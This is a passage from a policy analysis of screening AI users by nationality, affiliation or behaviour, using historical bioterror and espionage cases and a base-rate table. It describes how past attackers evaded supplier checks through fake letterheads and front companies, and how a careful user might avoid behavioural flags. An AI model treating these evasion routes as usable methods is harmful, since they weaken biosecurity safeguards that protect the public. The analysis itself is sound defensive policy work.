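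GAO found that nine of the 16 deemed-export investigations that ended in penalties between fiscal years 2004 and 2009 involved nationals of one country. This seems to support using nationality to identify dangerous users, but the licensing rule itself partly produces the pattern. Showing technology to a Canadian rarely requires a licence, so it rarely counts as a violation, whatever the Canadian does with the information.

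The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan is a better example. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch company that was helping to develop centrifuges for enriching uranium. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where they became the basis of much of its nuclear weapons programme. A licensing rule for Pakistanis would at least have made officials consider whether he should see the designs.

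A background check might still have cleared Khan, who took the job in 1972 and offered his help to Pakistan's government only after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. Likewise, according to a counterintelligence report quoted by the committee, the vast majority of foreigners who tried to steal technology had not come to the United States to do so, and foreign governments had not sent them. They discovered they had access to something valuable, then acted out of patriotism or for professional acclaim or money, which can tempt an American employee too.

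Foreign employees are also only one route to controlled technology. In 2006 the Defense Security Service, which helped to protect defence contractors, listed the methods that foreign collectors used. Simple requests for information made up 34%, attempts to buy controlled technology 32%, and the use of foreign employees 1%. The true share for employees is probably higher, since a suspicious email is easier to notice than an employee memorising information. Even so, a company that vetted only its staff would remain exposed to the most common known methods.

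Nationality is more useful for vetting an AI company's employees than its customers. An employer sees an engineer's documents and works with her every day, but an intelligence service posing as a customer can afford good forgeries or pay a local citizen to open the account. Affiliation can help when a state laboratory applies under its own name, but a careful state would use a front company.

### Lone attackers and small groups

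A person who wants to kill many people may have no connection to a foreign government. The best-known cases of chemical and biological terrorism show how poorly nationality and affiliation can identify such people.

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. Its leading chemist and its leading biologist had both studied at good Japanese universities. They were Japanese citizens living in Japan, so a Japanese rule against foreigners would not have affected them. An American AI provider that blocked only users from hostile countries would also have admitted them, because Japan is a close ally.

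An affiliation check might have done better after they joined Aum, if it had revealed whom they worked for. But Aum was a legally recognized religious organization and bought chemicals through front companies. The United States did not list it as a foreign terrorist organization until 1997, two years after the subway attack.

The 2001 anthrax letters are a harder case for identity checks. Someone posted anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a US citizen and anthrax specialist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

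Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist who the FBI concluded had mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed almost any gate based on nationality or affiliation. He had a security clearance, an excellent employer and a legitimate reason to ask detailed questions about anthrax. A panel of behavioural experts later concluded that information about his mental health should have kept him from getting the clearance, but that the Army had failed to follow it up. Citizenship and job title don't reveal that kind of information. Mental health information is also sensitive, and screening people on it would wrongly exclude many who are not dangerous.

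Two smaller cases show how easily an institution can provide cover. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, and 751 people became ill. They had bought the bacteria from a medical supplier through their commune's own clinic, which had an ordinary use for it. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with laboratory training, obtained plague bacteria by post by ordering them on the letterhead of a nonexistent laboratory. The supplier had asked for an affiliation but hadn't checked it properly.

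The September 11 attacks are the strongest counterexample. All 19 hijackers were foreign, and several had learned to fly at American flight schools. Barring all foreigners from those schools would have hindered them, but barring only citizens of states that sponsor terrorism would not have, because the hijackers came from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Lebanon. The United States now checks foreign student pilots individually instead of banning them.

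These cases are too few to show how often attackers are foreign, and attackers who use AI may differ from the people in them. But they do show that a gate could check every user's nationality and employer correctly and still admit people who later commit, or are suspected of, the kind of attack it was meant to prevent.

### A base-rate example

Even a signal that carries some information can perform poorly if very few people are dangerous. Suppose 800,000 citizens and 200,000 foreigners want a model's help with sensitive biology. Eight of the citizens and four of the foreigners want to cause mass casualties, so a foreigner is twice as likely as a citizen to be dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers.

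A nationality filter excludes all 200,000 foreigners. Four of them are dangerous, so it excludes about 50,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. It also admits the eight dangerous citizens. If foreigners were ten times as likely as citizens to be dangerous, 20 would be dangerous. The filter would then exclude about 10,000 harmless people for each dangerous one, but it would still admit the eight dangerous citizens.

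Now suppose the provider has a second signal based on what users do, such as repeatedly trying to get round safeguards or asking questions that don't fit their stated project. It flags 75% of dangerous users and 1% of harmless ones, whatever their nationality. The table compares four ways of using the two signals.

| Who is excluded | Dangerous people stopped | Harmless people excluded | Harmless people per dangerous one | Dangerous people admitted |
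|---|---|---|---|---|
| All foreigners | 4 | 200,000 | 50,000 | 8 |
| Anyone flagged | 9 | 10,000 | 1,100 | 3 |
| Only foreigners who are flagged | 3 | 2,000 | 670 | 9 |
| All foreigners, plus flagged citizens | 10 | 208,000 | 20,800 | 2 |

Being flagged multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by 75, while being a foreigner rather than a citizen only doubles them. If the provider already excludes everyone it flags, also banning foreigners stops one more dangerous person and excludes about 198,000 more harmless people.

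Someone who thinks a single attack could kill millions might accept excluding that many harmless users. But the provider could probably achieve more with the same effort, for example by having specialists review the 10,000 or so flagged accounts before excluding anyone. At an hour per account, the reviews would take about five full-time specialists a year, and most of the harmless users could keep their access.

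The flag may be much less accurate in practice. A careful attacker would avoid suspicious questions, and a user who needs only one answer may get it before any pattern appears. If the flag found only 25% of dangerous users, it would stop three and miss nine. It would still exclude far fewer harmless people than the nationality filter for each dangerous user it stopped, but neither would be good enough to protect information that could be used to start an epidemic.

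Nationality is much more informative when a company is vetting its own staff for a state's spies than when it is screening a million customers. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 employees, 100 of them from a country that is trying to steal its model's weights. Two of those 100 work for that government, as do two of the other 1,900. Excluding the 100 would deny 98 innocent people access, or 49 for each spy. This would be a serious injustice to the 98, and two spies would remain. With only 100 people to consider, the company could review each of them instead.

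### How the United States vets people who handle dangerous pathogens

The government already vets individuals for access to the most dangerous biological materials. It keeps a list of "select agents", such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The Harris case led Congress to order controls on transfers of these agents in 1996. After the anthrax letters, Congress added checks on the people who handle them.

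A laboratory must register with the government and name everyone who needs access. The FBI then does a security risk assessment, checking each person against criminal, immigration, terrorism and other records. Approval lasts up to three years. Unlike deemed-export licensing, the assessment applies to US citizens as well as foreigners.

The law bars several groups outright, including fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people convicted of serious crimes and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. It also bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, unless they have a green card. A Chinese doctoral student who passes the check can therefore work with anthrax, while an Iranian student without a green card can't, even with a clean record.

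These rules use nationality far more narrowly than a ban on all foreigners would. Nationality doesn't decide the outcome for most people, and the few listed nationalities account for only a small share of researchers. But the rules share a weakness with broader bans, because they exclude even an Iranian dissident who has good reason to hate his government.

The FBI check can also miss dangerous people, because it looks for a record and someone planning a first crime may not have one. Ivins kept his access for years after the checks began in 2003. Since 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous agents have also had to assess whether each person is suitable and watch for worrying changes in behaviour. This relies on colleagues who see the person regularly, and a provider of hosted AI has nobody in that position.

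An AI company can't search the FBI's records itself. It could ask a laboratory to confirm that a virologist has select-agent approval, which would be much better evidence than a passport or a university email address. But requiring this approval would exclude many legitimate scientists, because someone who designs vaccines on a computer may never need to handle a listed pathogen.

### Getting the same help elsewhere

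A gate stops an attacker only if the attacker can't get the same help from another model. By December 2026, the strongest models with downloadable weights came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the best American ones. SecureBio estimated the gap in biology at about four months. Someone who downloads such a model faces no identity check.

Export officials have long had to decide how to treat knowledge and goods that are also available abroad. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee would have required no licence for knowledge readily available abroad, although it allowed that the government might sometimes refuse to help on principle. The Export Administration Regulations also let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relax a control if foreign suppliers sell something comparable. Just Security notes that BIS does this item by item, which doesn't suit a foreign model that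 can produce information covered by many control-list entries.

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in May. A perfect gate on the closed model would delay an attacker by four months at most. Aum worked on its weapons for years and could easily have waited. The delay would be worth more if defenders used it, for example to fix vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders. Developers could also gate each new closed model, which would keep attackers some months behind the newest abilities.

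Refused users can turn to another model, but this undermines refusing everyone as much as it undermines answering only vetted users, so it isn't a reason to prefer either policy. Substitution matters more when the government shuts out many harmless people. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that every unpredictable interruption risks pushing companies and governments towards cheaper Chinese models that are nearly as good. If a foreign hospital switches for that reason, the American provider also loses its chance to notice misuse of the hospital's account.

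### Delay, traceability and false assurance

The best defence of an identity tier is that it makes access harder for attackers, whether or not it can recognize dangerous people. To pass verification, an attacker has to steal an account, forge documents or take a real job, which takes time and creates chances for mistakes. Harris, for example, attracted suspicion when he telephoned to ask why his plague bacteria hadn't arrived. An attacker without money or patience may give up or settle for a weaker model.

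Verification also lets investigators identify an account's owner. The anthrax investigators took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, and they relied partly on records of who had access to a particular flask of spores and who had been in the laboratory at night. If an attacker had used a verified AI account, investigators could check the logs for what the attacker asked and when. The prospect of being identified may deter some people, but it won't deter someone who is willing to die in the attack, and the committee warned in 2007 that many terrorists were.

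Knowing who the user is helps to trace and deter misuse, whether the user is a citizen or a foreigner. A provider could verify a German researcher's name and laboratory, keep logs of her use and give her access. Refusing her because she is German would do little to make misuse easier to trace and nothing to deter Americans.

The most serious risk of a nationality gate is that people will trust those who pass it. A provider that believes it has dealt with the threat by excluding foreigners may pay less attention to domestic users, or relax safeguards for them that it would otherwise have kept. In the anthrax case, the FBI drew on Ivins's expertise early in the investigation because he was one of the Army's leading specialists.

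In the base-rate example, monitoring everyone stops nine of the 12 dangerous people, including six of the eight who are citizens. Suppose the provider also bans all 200,000 foreigners, but then becomes complacent and flags only three of the dangerous citizens. It now stops seven people, those three citizens and the four dangerous foreigners, so two more get through than with monitoring alone.
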